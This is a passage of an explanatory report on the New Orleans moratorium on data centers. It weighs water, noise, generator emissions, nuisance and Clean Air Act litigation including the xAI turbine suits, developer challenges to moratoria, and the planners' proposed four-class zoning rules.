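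Large data centers in West Des Moines, Iowa, had a ratio of at least 6.45. At that ratio, the 20-megawatt data center would need about 480,000 gallons on its worst day, which is more than it could use for cooling. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing all the heat from 20 megawatts for a day would evaporate about 186,000 gallons. Data centers evaporate 70 to 90 percent of the water they take in, so this one would take in between 210,000 and 270,000 gallons, less than 0.2 percent of what the city produces on an average day.

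### A full river and an old water system

New Orleans takes its drinking water from the Mississippi, and the planners wrote that the city has "ample access to water". The Carrollton treatment plant supplies an average of 144 million gallons a day to the city's east bank, including New Orleans East, according to SWBNO's *Water Quality Master Plan* (2026). A smaller plant in Algiers supplies 10.4 million to the west bank. SWBNO expects demand to fall as the population shrinks. It concluded that its plants have enough capacity for the next 50 years, even on days of peak demand.

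The city's difficulty is the poor condition of its water treatment plants and pipes. The Carrollton plant has had no significant equipment upgrades since the 1950s, and replacing its treatment processes would cost about $1.7 billion over 15 years. In the last three months of 2025, the utility's own crews opened work orders for 376 main breaks and more than 3,400 leaks in service lines. When the river is low, salt water moves upstream from the Gulf and can corrode pipes, releasing lead into the water.

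SWBNO billed customers for 28 percent of the water it produced in 2025. The other 38.8 billion gallons leaked away, went to public bodies that don't have to pay, or went unrecorded because of theft, faulty meters and billing errors. The 20-megawatt data center would use as much water in a year as SWBNO left unbilled every six hours, on average.

Ample treatment capacity is a poor reason to dismiss a neighbor's worry about water pressure, since the main on a particular street can still be weak. At its peak, the data center could take nearly 190 gallons a minute from one connection. SWBNO would need to test the pipes around the site, and the developer should pay for any that SWBNO has to enlarge.

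### Were council members right about water?

A data center that might fit in New Orleans would have almost no effect on how much water the city has. JP Morrell told the January meeting that data centers have "tremendous effects on water availability", WWNO reported, which can be true of a very large data center or a dry region. Even a 2,000-megawatt campus, the size of Meta's first plan for Hyperion, would use an average of about 5 percent of the city's current water production at the industry's usual rate. On the hottest days it could use 14 to 18 percent, which would seriously strain the city's failing equipment.

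Beverly Wright of the Deep South Center for Environmental Justice said that data supported her warning about higher water bills, but her statement included none. The 20-megawatt data center would increase the amount of water SWBNO bills for by about 0.2 percent, so it would hardly change anyone's rate unless other customers had to pay for new pipes. Wright also feared contaminated water. The planners gave that fear some support, writing that open-loop cooling systems can cause more waste and pollution than closed-loop ones. The city could address most of this risk by requiring closed-loop cooling and treatment of any discharge.

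Water use is therefore a weak reason to ban small or medium data centers in New Orleans, though it is a better reason to ask every developer how much water the building would use on the day it uses the most.

### Fans, generator tests and distance

Most of a data center's noise comes from cooling, and its fans run day and night. Systems that evaporate less water usually have to move more air, so a developer who switches to dry cooling because of complaints about water may make the noise worse. Backup generators can be louder than the fans, but they normally run only during tests and power cuts.

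People who live near data centers report headaches, poor sleep and a lower quality of life, according to BRG, which does not say how loud the data centers were. WTOP also mentioned noise pollution around Hyperion, but construction noise is a poor predictor of how the finished data center will sound.

Sound weakens in a predictable way as it spreads out from a single point:

drop in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(farther distance ÷ nearer distance)

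The equipment's sound falls by 20 decibels between 50 and 500 feet, because the distance is ten times greater. Each 10-decibel drop cuts the sound's intensity to a tenth, but people hear it as roughly half as loud. The equipment would therefore sound about a quarter as loud at 500 feet as at 50 feet.

New Orleans limits noise in residential areas to 60 decibels during the day, with peaks of up to 70 for no more than a few minutes an hour, according to Marlyville.me's *Get to Know the Noise Ordinance*, from a neighborhood website. Equipment that produces 80 decibels at 50 feet would just meet the 60-decibel limit at 500 feet:

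| Distance from equipment | Sound level | Compared with the 60-decibel limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 feet | 80 dB | 20 over |
| 100 feet | 74 dB | 14 over |
| 200 feet | 68 dB | 8 over |
| 500 feet | 60 dB | At the limit |
| 1,000 feet | 54 dB | 6 under |

The 500-foot distance from homes that the planners proposed would make a large difference to noise. If the house nearest the Read Boulevard site had been 100 feet from the fans, the fans could have produced at most 66 decibels at 50 feet without breaking the daytime limit.

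The real drop in noise could be smaller than the table shows. Sound from a single point falls by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, but close to a long row of fans it may fall by only 3. If that continued from 50 to 500 feet, the total drop would be 10 decibels instead of 20. Ten identical fans also produce 10 decibels more than one. Walls around the equipment, quieter fans and other buildings can reduce the noise.

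Noise is harder to manage at night because servers keep running while people sleep and traffic dies down. A night limit of 55 decibels, for example, would allow the equipment in the table to produce only 75 decibels at 50 feet. An hour-long generator test is too long to qualify for the allowance for brief peaks, so it would have to stay under the ordinary limit or have the city's permission.

### Why a hum can disturb people within the limit

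A data center can meet a decibel limit and still keep someone awake. Large fans and transformers produce a lot of low-frequency sound, which walls and windows block less well than high-pitched sound, so a neighbor who shuts the window may still hear a hum. A steady tone is also easier to notice than fluctuating traffic noise of the same level.

Inspectors usually set noise meters to A-weighting, which reduces low-frequency sounds because people hear them less well. A 100-hertz hum at 60 decibels reads as about 41 on that setting. A-weighting is reasonable for judging how loud a sound seems, but it can underestimate how much a constant hum bothers someone in a quiet bedroom. A city can address this by setting separate limits for low frequencies and for steady tones.

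The health department runs the city's noise program, and police respond to complaints. Each day of a continuing violation is a separate offense, according to Commercial Acoustics' *New Orleans Noise Ordinance Testing for Entertainment Venues*, so fines could add up quickly for equipment that never stops. But it is much easier to design a quiet cooling system than to replace a loud one, and neighbors would live with the noise while the city and the company argued about measurements.

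Other cities are trying to settle these questions before they approve data centers. In Louisville, Kentucky, council members visited a data center with noise buffering in November 2026 and heard from local manufacturers about ways to reduce sound. They delayed a vote on new rules and extended a moratorium, according to The Louisville Focal's *Louisville Data Center Rules Delayed as Council Weighs Noise, Siting Concerns* (2026).

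The residents near Read Boulevard had a stronger case on noise than on the other two complaints, because noise depends heavily on distance and their houses were very close to the site. Noise is a much weaker objection to a data center inside a downtown office tower or deep within an industrial area.

### Diesel generators

Most data centers keep diesel generators to keep their servers running during a power outage. Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which can cause asthma, heart disease and early death. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats fine particles as harmful even below the legal limits, so a data center that complies with its air permit may still do some harm to people's health.

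In an ordinary year the generators hardly run. Operators in Virginia often run them for 10 to 20 hours a year for maintenance, according to *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024). In 2023, Virginia's data centers emitted about 7 percent of what their permits allowed. Under certain conditions, federal rules also let data centers run generators for up to 50 hours a year to help the grid when it is short of power. A data center that used all 50 hours would run its generators several times as long as one that only ran them for maintenance.

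New Orleans has more reason than most cities to worry about long outages. In a ten-day outage after a hurricane, a data center's backup generators would run for 240 hours, as much as they would in 12 to 24 years of routine maintenance. Virginia officials concluded that a data center could reach its annual emissions limit within a few days if its generators ran continuously. Without power for air conditioning, neighbors would probably have their windows open, and many would be running small generators of their own.

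Shorter outages are more frequent but matter less. One on May 25, 2025, affected parts of the city and interrupted a few sewer pumping stations (SWBNO, 2025). A data center's generators would typically start within seconds of such an outage and stop when the power returned.

The city could reduce the harm by requiring generators to meet the EPA's Tier 4 standard. Tier 4 generators have better exhaust controls than the Tier 2 models common in Northern Virginia, but they cost more and are more complicated to run. The city could also require operators to test generators one at a time, on weekdays, when the wind is not blowing toward homes. Gas turbines that supply a data center's everyday power, like those behind a legal dispute in Memphis, are a separate and larger problem because they can run all year.

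### The national health-cost estimates

The best-known estimate of what data centers cost the public in health comes from Han and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of California, Riverside, or Caltech. They estimated the pollution from data centers' generators and from the power plants that supply them, and then calculated the harm in four steps:

1. They assumed that generators emit 10 percent of what their permits allow, and applied Virginia's emissions per unit of electricity to the rest of the country.
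2. They assigned data centers a share of each region's power plant pollution equal to their share of its electricity use.
3. They put both amounts into COBRA, an EPA computer model that estimates how pollution spreads and how many people become ill or die in each county.
4. The model assigned a dollar value to each illness and death.

Their main results are as follows:

| Year and growth forecast | Deaths | Total health cost | Cost per household |
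|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 433 | $6.7 billion | $47 |
| 2028, low growth | 705 | $11.7 billion | $79 |
| 2028, high growth | 1,262 | $20.9 billion | $142 |

Power plants accounted for 92 percent of the health cost of data centers in 2023, and backup generators for the rest. Data centers caused only about 1.3 percent of the national health cost of burning fuel in power plants, factories and buildings. But the cost per household in the worst-affected county was about seven times the national average. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants help supply data centers across the border in Virginia.

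People often cite the paper's figure of more than $20 billion, which assumes high growth. Smith and colleagues' more recent forecast of electricity use in 2028 is about halfway between the low and high cases. If health costs rise in proportion to electricity use, they would total about $17 billion.

The 2023 total cost works out to about $15 million per death, so most of it is probably the value that economists place on avoiding a death, with hospital bills a small part. This is a normal way to judge pollution rules, but it means most of the total is probably not money that anyone will pay.

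Other weaknesses could make the estimate too high or too low. COBRA is a simplified screening tool, and its baseline emissions reflect regulations as of May 2018. Han and colleagues acknowledge that later changes make the results substantially uncertain. They also divide pollution by average electricity use, but a new data center may make particular plants run more, and those could be cleaner or dirtier than average. They leave out the pollution from making servers. Their death counts are model estimates, and nobody has traced deaths to individual data centers.

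At the 2023 national average, a 20-megawatt data center would cause about $5.3 million a year in health costs, including roughly $400,000 from its generators. If a long outage raised the generators' emissions from 10 percent to 100 percent of their permitted level, their share would rise to about $4 million that year. These figures give only a rough sense of scale. Han and colleagues warn against using their results to support or oppose a specific project, and New Orleans differs from the national average in its power plants, weather and number of people living downwind.

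The estimates are even less useful for a family living across the street from a data center, because COBRA calculates averages for whole counties and diesel exhaust is strongest near the generator. An air quality study for a particular site would have to account for the number and size of the generators, the height of their exhaust pipes, the prevailing wind and the distance to the nearest home.

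A zoning rule that moves a data center away from homes would reduce residents' exposure to its generators but would not reduce pollution from power plants. If a data center downtown caused Entergy's gas plant in Michoud to run more often, people miles away in New Orleans East would breathe more of the plant's exhaust.

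## The comparison with refineries and chemical plants

The day after the vote, New Orleans lawyer Michael Mims told companies that fights over data centers were starting to look like fights over refineries. He made the comparison in *Data Centers Are the New Industrial Neighbors* (2026), an article on the website of his firm, Liskow & Lewis.

Mims expects zoning disputes over data centers to be environmental cases from the start, because opponents already talk about diesel exhaust, noise and water. Neighbors could still appeal permits or sue after a data center wins approval. He thinks their first private claims will be for nuisance, which is easier to allege than poisoning and hard to disprove. He also warns that backup generators and gas turbines expose data centers to suits under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution.

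Liskow & Lewis defends industrial companies against challenges to their permits, and Mims wrote the article to advise them. He recommends measuring noise, dust and traffic before construction, so that a company can later show which problems it did not cause. He also tells companies to be careful what they promise neighbors, because a court might enforce it. The firm has a commercial reason to make the risk sound large, but its advice about promises is just as useful to residents. If a developer offers quiet fans or fewer generator tests, residents should ask the City Council to write the offer into the approval.

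### What Louisiana law lets a neighbor claim

In a nuisance claim, someone accuses a neighbor of unreasonably harming their use of their own property. Louisiana's basic rules for these claims are in three articles of its Civil Code.

Article 667 lets owners do as they please with their land unless they damage a neighbor's property or stop the neighbor from enjoying it. To collect damages, the neighbor must show that the owner knew or should have known about the harm, could have prevented it with reasonable care, and failed to do so. Article 668 excludes mere inconvenience, such as the shade from a taller house next door. Under Article 669, local regulations and customs determine how much smoke and smell from factories and similar operations a neighbor has to tolerate.

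Suppose a data center's fans kept a family near Read Boulevard awake. The company could hardly say it had not foreseen the noise, so the dispute would probably be over whether quieter fans or a wall would have been reasonable. The company would call the hum an inconvenience and, if it had complied with the noise ordinance, point that out. The family would reply that nobody expects industrial fans on a street of single-family houses. That reply would be weaker if the council had already rezoned the site as commercial, so residents have good reason to fight a rezoning rather than count on a lawsuit later.

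Louisiana courts apply these rules to noise. In *Yokum v. 615 Bourbon Street* (2008), the state's Supreme Court let French Quarter residents sue a building's owner over loud music from the bar that rented it. A company that builds a data center and leases it out therefore can't assume that only the tenant is liable. Judges can also order an owner to stop or reduce a nuisance without proof of carelessness, which article 667 requires only for damages.

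Under the article's exception for pile driving and blasting with explosives, an owner must pay for damage even after taking every reasonable care. This matters in New Orleans, where large buildings usually stand on piles because the soil is soft. But the exception doesn't cover running a refinery, so a refinery's neighbors generally have to prove carelessness, as a data center's neighbors would.

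### Nuisance suits against data centers

Mims was mostly right about nuisance. By July 2026, residents had filed a series of class actions against working data centers, according to Faegre Drinker's *Data Centers in the Crosshairs* (2026), another law firm's advice to developers. Almost all of them concern noise from cooling equipment, generators or turbines. The plaintiffs say that operators failed to use available soundproofing, which is close to what article 667 would require them to prove in Louisiana. Many plaintiffs live between half a mile and a mile away, at least five times the distance that New Orleans planners proposed. The planners' 500 feet may therefore be too short for the largest data centers.

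The best-known case is *Haley v. X.AI Corp.*, which three residents of Southaven, Mississippi, filed in federal court on June 8, 2026. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, runs a gas turbine plant there to power data centers across the state line in Memphis. The residents say that constant noise and vibration disturb their sleep, cause anxiety and ringing in the ears, and lower the value of their homes, Mississippi Free Press reported. More than 10,000 people live in the affected area. The residents are suing for private and public nuisance, negligence and emotional distress, and they want damages and an order to reduce the noise.

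In July, xAI and SpaceX asked the court to throw out several of the claims, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. A similar class action against Alliance Cloud Services is in federal court in Michigan. *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026), Arnold & Porter's survey of the litigation, reports that most data center suits were still at an early stage in mid-August. Residents can easily allege nuisance, but these suits don't yet show that they can win.

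Residents in Oregon had more success with a claim that wastewater from an Amazon data center's cooling system had added nitrates to their groundwater and drinking water. Evaporation in a cooling tower can concentrate contaminants in the wastewater. In June 2026, a federal judge gave preliminary approval to a settlement, reportedly worth $20.5 million, that would pay for cleaner drinking water. New Orleans is less exposed to this problem because its drinking water comes from the Mississippi, not local wells.

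Mims's claim that zoning fights immediately become environmental cases needs more qualification. Arnold & Porter found that the most common challenges concern local zoning, often the procedure officials followed. A Virginia court invalidated three data center rezonings because the county had advertised proposed ordinances before the public could read them. The developer later abandoned the project, according to Napoli Shkolnik's *Data Center Bans & Moratoriums*. People worried about noise and air quality may therefore have a better chance of winning by challenging a defective public notice.

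### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it builds a major source of pollution. In areas that meet federal air standards, a gas turbine plant needs this permit if it could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) against xAI. The company must show that the plant will not push pollution above federal limits and must install the best available controls. The public can comment before construction starts.

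If the government does not enforce these rules, the act lets any person sue. Such a citizen suit works as follows:

1. The person notifies the company, the state and the EPA, then waits 60 days.
2. If the government is already diligently prosecuting the violation, the suit can't go ahead.
3. Otherwise, a judge can order the company to comply and to pay penalties.

The penalties go to the federal government, so a neighbor who wants compensation has to bring another claim, such as nuisance.

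The NAACP, a national civil rights organization, first used this procedure against xAI in Memphis. In June 2025 it gave notice of a suit, saying the company was running turbines without permits near Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood. The county health department approved 15 permanent turbines in July. The NAACP and another group appealed, but the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal 6-1 on December 15, the Memphis Flyer reported.

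By then, xAI had installed 27 more turbines in Southaven, less than ten miles away. The NAACP, represented by Earthjustice, sued over those turbines on April 14, 2026, 60 days after giving notice. It says they could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold for a permit. In October, Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) put the figure at more than 5,000 tons, presumably because xAI had added turbines.

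xAI says that the turbines are exempt because they sit on trailers and will stay for less than a year, which makes them temporary "mobile sources". Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that it agreed. But the turbines weigh more than 200,000 pounds each, and the EPA wrote in January 2026 that a turbine on a trailer can still be stationary, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the suit and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reported.

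In June the Justice Department also asked the court to dismiss the case, citing the military's reliance on xAI's model. Brown ruled on October 19 that the department could join the suit but could not end it. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the department has also filed a claim asking the court to declare that it has the power to end the suit. An appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit, which also covers Louisiana, so its ruling could determine whether people in New Orleans can bring a citizen suit over the federal government's objection.

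The NAACP wants penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year would cost at most about $45 million, far less than the $20 billion that Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, says xAI is investing in the state. An order to shut down the turbines would matter much more. Reeves says it would immediately disrupt the state's economy, according to Our Tupelo. The court scheduled a hearing on the request for that order for August 24, but neither of Brown's October rulings stopped the turbines.

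xAI expects to finish a permanent power plant at the site in early 2027, so it may no longer need the temporary turbines by the time the court reaches a final judgment. Suing a polluter after it starts running is a slow way to protect the neighbors. This supports the New Orleans council's decision to halt approvals before anyone built.

The Southaven case would not apply easily to the data centers that New Orleans planners would allow. The 27 turbines have a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. A 20-megawatt data center that ran entirely on similar turbines could emit:

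1,700 tons ÷ 495 MW × 20 MW = 69 tons of nitrogen oxides a year

This is well below the 250-ton threshold, which similar turbines would reach at about 73 megawatts. A 20-megawatt data center with its own turbines would probably still need a state air permit, and the noise could keep people awake. But hyperscale data centers that build their own power plants face the largest Clean Air Act risks.

### The St. James Parish suit

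The comparison with chemical plants is also about where officials put unwanted projects. St. James Parish is on the stretch of the Mississippi between New Orleans and Baton Rouge that many people call Cancer Alley. In March 2023, two community groups and a Baptist church there sued the parish in federal court and asked for a moratorium on new petrochemical plants.

The plaintiffs said parish officials had steered plants toward Black neighborhoods for decades. When they sued, 20 of the parish's 24 industrial facilities were in two majority-Black districts. They claimed violations of equal protection, the constitutional ban on slavery and its remnants, and their property and religious rights. The religious claims concerned the burial places of enslaved ancestors on industrial land.

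The district court dismissed the suit in November 2023, mainly because it traced the harm to a land use plan the parish adopted in 2014 and found that the residents had sued too late. In April 2025, the Fifth Circuit ruled that the residents could challenge a continuing pattern of decisions and sent the case back to the district court. It did not decide whether the parish had discriminated.

The parish had shown that it could impose a moratorium. In 2022 it halted large solar projects after people in a mostly White area objected to one, according to the lawsuit, but it did not take up the residents' request for a halt on heavy industry. New Orleans East residents were in a much better position. The council voted for their moratorium about a week after the petition against the data center began, while people in St. James had to ask a judge for one because their own officials would not impose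 it.

If a later council approved a data center in New Orleans East, the St. James ruling might help residents challenge it as part of a pattern. But they would first need evidence that the city had treated other neighborhoods better.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

For someone living next door, a large data center can resemble a refinery. It can hum all night, and its construction can fill the roads with trucks, although a refinery may keep bringing trucks for as long as it operates. It may also add pollution to a neighborhood that already has too much, where even a source that looks small in a permit application may matter to residents. When the county health department approved xAI's permit for the Memphis turbines, the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), which opposed the permit, said that cancer risks in South Memphis were four times the national average.

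People also distrust both industries for similar reasons. Companies often negotiate in private and then ask neighbors to rely on their assurances. When a lawyer advises developers to limit enforceable promises, neighbors have good reason to doubt unwritten ones.

The comparison is much weaker for toxic chemicals. Refineries and chemical plants handle dangerous substances, some of which escape into the air. In LaPlace, upriver from New Orleans, Denka's synthetic rubber plant emitted chloroprene, which the EPA considers a likely cause of cancer. EPA estimates put the cancer risk from air pollution in nearby neighborhoods among the highest in the country. An ordinary data center poses no comparable chemical risk. James Ramsey III was right to distinguish his project from a toxic waste dump if he planned only servers, batteries and a few backup generators.

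A data center with its own gas plant is a partial exception. The 27 turbines at xAI's Southaven plant could emit up to 19 tons a year of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Federal law treats a site as a major source of hazardous air pollution if it could emit 10 tons a year of any one such chemical, so by that measure the plant belongs with heavy industry. At the same rate per megawatt, turbines for a 20-megawatt data center could emit about 0.8 tons a year.

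Refineries and chemical plants also carry a much greater risk of a serious accident. In August 2023, a leak at Marathon's refinery in Garyville, also upriver, started a fire in its storage tanks, and officials told people within two miles to leave. A data center's batteries can burn and its diesel tanks can leak, which is a reason to keep it away from homes, but it doesn't store crude oil or large tanks of chemicals that could endanger people over such a wide area.

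A data center can also harm people who live nowhere near it. Most of a refinery's pollution comes from the refinery itself, so neighbors know the source and regulators can limit it in the refinery's permit. Han and colleagues estimate that a data center that uses the public grid does most of its harm to health through pollution from power plants.

Someone who lives near Entergy's gas plant in Michoud would have trouble suing a data center downtown, because the plant has its own permits and supplies many customers. In Wisconsin, the Sierra Club is trying to address part of this problem with a lawsuit over an environmental review that it says left out facilities connected to a data center. The New Orleans council can address the problem more directly because it regulates the electric utility.

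### Developers who sue over moratoria

Local governments can also face lawsuits for stopping data centers. They adopted 80 moratoria in June 2026 alone, according to a count that Arnold & Porter cited, compared with 59 in all of 2025. Developers have challenged several of them. The table describes three cases from WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a law firm's advice to developers:

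| Place | Developer's main argument | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Hill County, Texas | Texas counties generally have no zoning power | The county repealed the halt after two weeks, and the developer dropped its $100 million suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees |
| Chatham County, North Carolina | It spent over $11 million on a 750-megawatt project after receiving a zoning permit | The developer has asked the court to invalidate the halt |
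| Imperial County, California | An emergency halt requires an immediate threat, and public opposition is not one | At a hearing in July 2026, the court pressed the county to identify the harm |

As of mid-August, no court had made a final ruling on whether any of these moratoria was legal, according to Arnold & Porter. But a developer can win without a ruling, as Hill County's retreat shows, because a small government may not want to risk $100 million.

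New Orleans is in a stronger position than any of the three. Unlike a Texas county, it has clear authority over zoning, and its charter provides for interim districts. It used that ordinary process and did not have to declare an emergency. MS Solar Grid Data had no zoning permit comparable to the one in Chatham County, and its land was in a residential district.

The company blamed the council's motions when it withdrew, but it would have a hard time claiming damages. Its project needed a rezoning that the council was free to refuse, so the halt did not take away an existing right to build. Nobody appears to have sued New Orleans over the moratorium.

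A developer who already owned commercial land and had a pending application might have a better case. That developer could have objected to New Orleans acting because of one project, and to the city stopping approvals on January 28, nearly two months before the planning commission's scheduled hearing. Napoli Shkolnik warns that rules made in direct response to one project invite lawsuits. In Kentucky, a company sued Cave City after the city passed a one-year moratorium within days of receiving plans for a large data center.

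The length of the halt could also matter. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt on development around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, but it suggested that judges should be especially skeptical of a moratorium that lasts more than a year. The New Orleans halt will probably last about eighteen months, or nearly two years with its one extension, so the city should be prepared to show that it used the extra time to write rules.

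A permanent ban would be legally riskier than a pause, because the city could no longer say that it only needed time to study the problem. A developer is suing Andover Township, New Jersey, over an outright ban. Lawyers for cities in Tennessee say that local governments there generally can't prohibit a lawful business altogether. Louisiana courts might disagree, but New Orleans would find it easier to defend a ban limited to data centers too large for its land and power supply than one that also covered a floor of servers in a downtown building.

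## Whether the proposed zoning rules would keep data centers out

On July 21, 2026, city planning staff finished a proposal for permanent rules that would ban the largest data centers throughout New Orleans and let the City Council approve smaller ones case by case. These rules would have stopped the project near Read Boulevard. But they would let a developer apply to put servers in a downtown office tower, or to build a data center of up to 100,000 square feet on industrial land. A drafting mistake also leaves a gap in the ban on large data centers.

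### How the planners wrote the rules

The planning commission first took up the subject on March 24, when its staff asked for another 30 days. Residents spoke against allowing data centers, and at least seven people emailed that day to oppose them, according to the New Orleans City Planning Commission. One wrote that the jobs would be temporary, and another wrote that enormous data banks intrude on people's privacy. Commissioner Flick noted the lack of proper codes and procedures for data centers, and Commissioner Joshi-Gupta was concerned about allowing them in New Orleans. The commission voted 6-0 to postpone the matter to April 28.

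The staff then decided they needed much more time. On April 23 the council gave the commission until October 23, and five days later the commission voted 7-0 to postpone the matter to July 28. The commission could wait because the halt on approvals was already in effect.

The planners' working group with Entergy and public agencies met on May 13, June 17 and July 8. The planners also spoke to DartPoints, the company that stores the city government's data, and heard from officials in cities such as Chicago, Austin and Madison.

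The planners' list of the group's members includes no residents or neighborhood organizations. The Alliance for Affordable Energy had suggested adding community representatives, and asked on June 9 whether the group had any. Two weeks later, a planner replied by email, inviting the Alliance to send its position paper but not answering the question.

The planners had good reason to include Entergy, since only the utility knows how much power it can deliver to a given street. But its parent company wants the moratorium lifted, and none of the participants represented the people who might live beside a data center.

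### The four classes

The planners sorted data centers by floor area and electricity use:

| Class | Floor area | Power | Where the rules would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessory | Up to 2,000 square feet and 25% of the main use's floor area | No limit given | As part of another business or institution |
| Small | Up to 20,000 square feet | Up to 5 MW | Conditional use in 16 districts |
| Medium | Up to 100,000 square feet | Up to 20 MW | Conditional use in 5 districts |
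| Large or hyperscale | More than 100,000 square feet | More than 20 MW | Nowhere |

A small data center has to meet both limits. One that covers 15,000 square feet but uses 10 megawatts would therefore count as medium.

The 16 districts for small data centers appear to be three commercial districts, four districts for educational, medical and life science uses, four industrial districts and five of the seven downtown districts. Medium data centers could go only in the four industrial districts and CBD-7, a downtown district meant for large bioscience developments. The planners considered also allowing them in CBD-1, another downtown district, because of the Plaza Tower site, but decided against it.

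Developers would need a council vote to open a small or medium data center. Some of the places the planners studied are more permissive. Lawton, Oklahoma, allows data centers under 2 megawatts in most industrial districts if the electric company confirms in writing that it can serve them without harming existing customers. Albemarle County, Virginia, permits data centers of up to 40,000 square feet in industrial districts.

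The planners didn't explain how they chose their limits. The floor-area limits of 2,000, 20,000 and 100,000 square feet match those in rules proposed in DeKalb County, Georgia, and the 20-megawatt limit is close to the threshold in Seattle's moratorium. The planners may have borrowed these numbers, which would be a reasonable way to start, but New Orleans would still need to check that they suit its own grid and buildings.

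The accessory class largely keeps the interim ban's exemption for a company's own server room but adds the 25 percent limit, so a 4,000-square-foot office could have a server room of at most 1,000 square feet. The interim ban forbids a 3,000-square-foot server room at a hospital. Under the proposed rules, the hospital could apply for a small data center or include the room in its institutional master plan, a separate approval process for medical and educational campuses.

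The planners also included accessory rooms in the definition of a data center, although the interim ban had excluded them. The proposed distance rule applies to "all data center facilities", so read literally, it could stop a law office near houses from having a server closet. The planners almost certainly did not intend that, and one sentence exempting accessory rooms would fix it.

They also kept the interim definition's vague phrase "data mining facilities", although the council's January motion had explicitly named cryptocurrency mining and server farms.

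### What a developer would have to do

Before the council voted on a data center, its developer would have to satisfy these requirements:

- Get a statement from Entergy, the Sewerage and Water Board and the Council Utilities Regulatory Office after they review whether the city's utilities can supply the project.
- Estimate its electricity and water use, its noise at the property line and its traffic, describe any backup generators, and explain how it would reduce the effects.
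- Stay at least 500 feet from land zoned residential and, in industrial districts, 500 feet from any other data center.
- Put no more than one data center in any downtown building.
- Enclose the servers, and surround outdoor equipment with masonry walls at least as high as the equipment.
- Generate no power on the site except for backup.

Any data center that won approval would need approval again before it could expand its building or use more electricity or water. Without this rule, a company could get around the size limits by winning approval for 5 megawatts and later installing servers that use 15.

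The utility review would cover whether the city can supply a data center with utilities, but not whether other customers would help pay for that service. The three reviewers would write their own procedures, so a developer cannot yet know how demanding the review would be.

A developer would have to predict how loud the equipment would be at the property line, but the planners set no decibel limit for data centers, so the city's ordinary noise ordinance would apply. The planners could have copied the detailed decibel limits and testing methods in a model ordinance they had looked at from PennFuture, a Pennsylvania environmental group. The walls would help with the noise, although their stated purpose is to hide the equipment.

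The planners did not require closed-loop cooling either. DeKalb County's proposal would require it for every data center, along with an annual report on whether the owner is still complying.

The council could impose all these conditions on individual projects. That would let it adjust them to each site, but residents would have to argue for quiet fans and closed-loop cooling every time a company applied. If the ordinance included the common conditions, residents wouldn't have to repeat those arguments, and developers would know what to expect.

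The 500-foot distance also has a loophole because it is measured from land zoned residential, rather than from where people live. It would probably not protect people in apartments in the downtown business districts or children at a school on commercial land. Yet an empty lot zoned for houses could block a data center that would disturb nobody.

### Why the planners would allow small data centers

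The planners' main reason was that a data center's effects grow with its size. They had found four data centers downtown and judged their effects to be slight. A small data center can look like any other business from outside. The planners cited companies across the country that put servers in abandoned strip malls and in empty offices, usually on less than a full floor.

Laura Bryan, one of the planners, told the commission that a data center "could be an appropriate use" for some of New Orleans's empty offices, Axios reported. The planners also argued that data centers might fit the city's goal of fostering emerging industries, though they acknowledged that the goal was aimed more at medicine and film.

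Bryan and her colleagues make a persuasive case for small data centers on noise and water. Their case is less complete on electricity, because they never learned how much the existing downtown centers use. But five megawatts is only 0.4 percent of the city's record peak demand, so a few small data centers would be unlikely to strain the whole system. A particular building's wiring or the nearest substation could still be too weak, but that should show up in the utility review.

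The planners wrote that their rules would turn properties that don't conform to the zoning ordinance into ones that do, but they didn't know the sizes of the four existing downtown centers, so they couldn't know whether this was true of them. A 25,000-square-foot center, for example, would be too large for the small class and, unless it is in CBD-7, in the wrong district for the medium class. The planners also didn't explain whether existing centers would need council approval to expand. The expansion rule applies to data centers approved as conditional uses, and these four opened before that category existed.

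The planners' case for medium data centers is weaker. They would allow them on the scarce industrial land that council president JP Morrell had wanted to protect. The buildings would not be huge (100,000 square feet on one story covers about 2.3 acres), but they might employ very few people. The planners concluded that allowing them would not conflict with the master plan, but did not estimate how many jobs the land might otherwise support.

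They also did not estimate how much of the available land is more than 500 feet from residential zoning. That number would show whether the rules allow medium data centers in dozens of places or almost nowhere, and the city should be able to calculate it from its zoning maps.

### The site near Read Boulevard

The proposed rules would have blocked MS Solar Grid Data's project in two ways. Its plots were in a single-family residential district, where the rules would have allowed only accessory data centers. If the council had rezoned the plots as commercial, a small data center would have become a conditional use, but the site would still have been too close to the houses across the street, which were far less than 500 feet away.

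The second protection, the citywide distance rule, matters more for residents. Without it, a future council could rezone the land and approve the data center in the same week. The rule would require the council to waive or change the distance as well. The planners did not specify whether the council could waive the rule for one project. The council should settle that before adopting the rules, because neighbors would have much less certainty if it could.

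The ban on generating power exempts only backup power, so a company that advertised solar-powered data centers could not have run its servers on its own solar panels. The planners were thinking of noisy, polluting power plants, but their wording also covers solar panels. It would be easy to exempt solar power.

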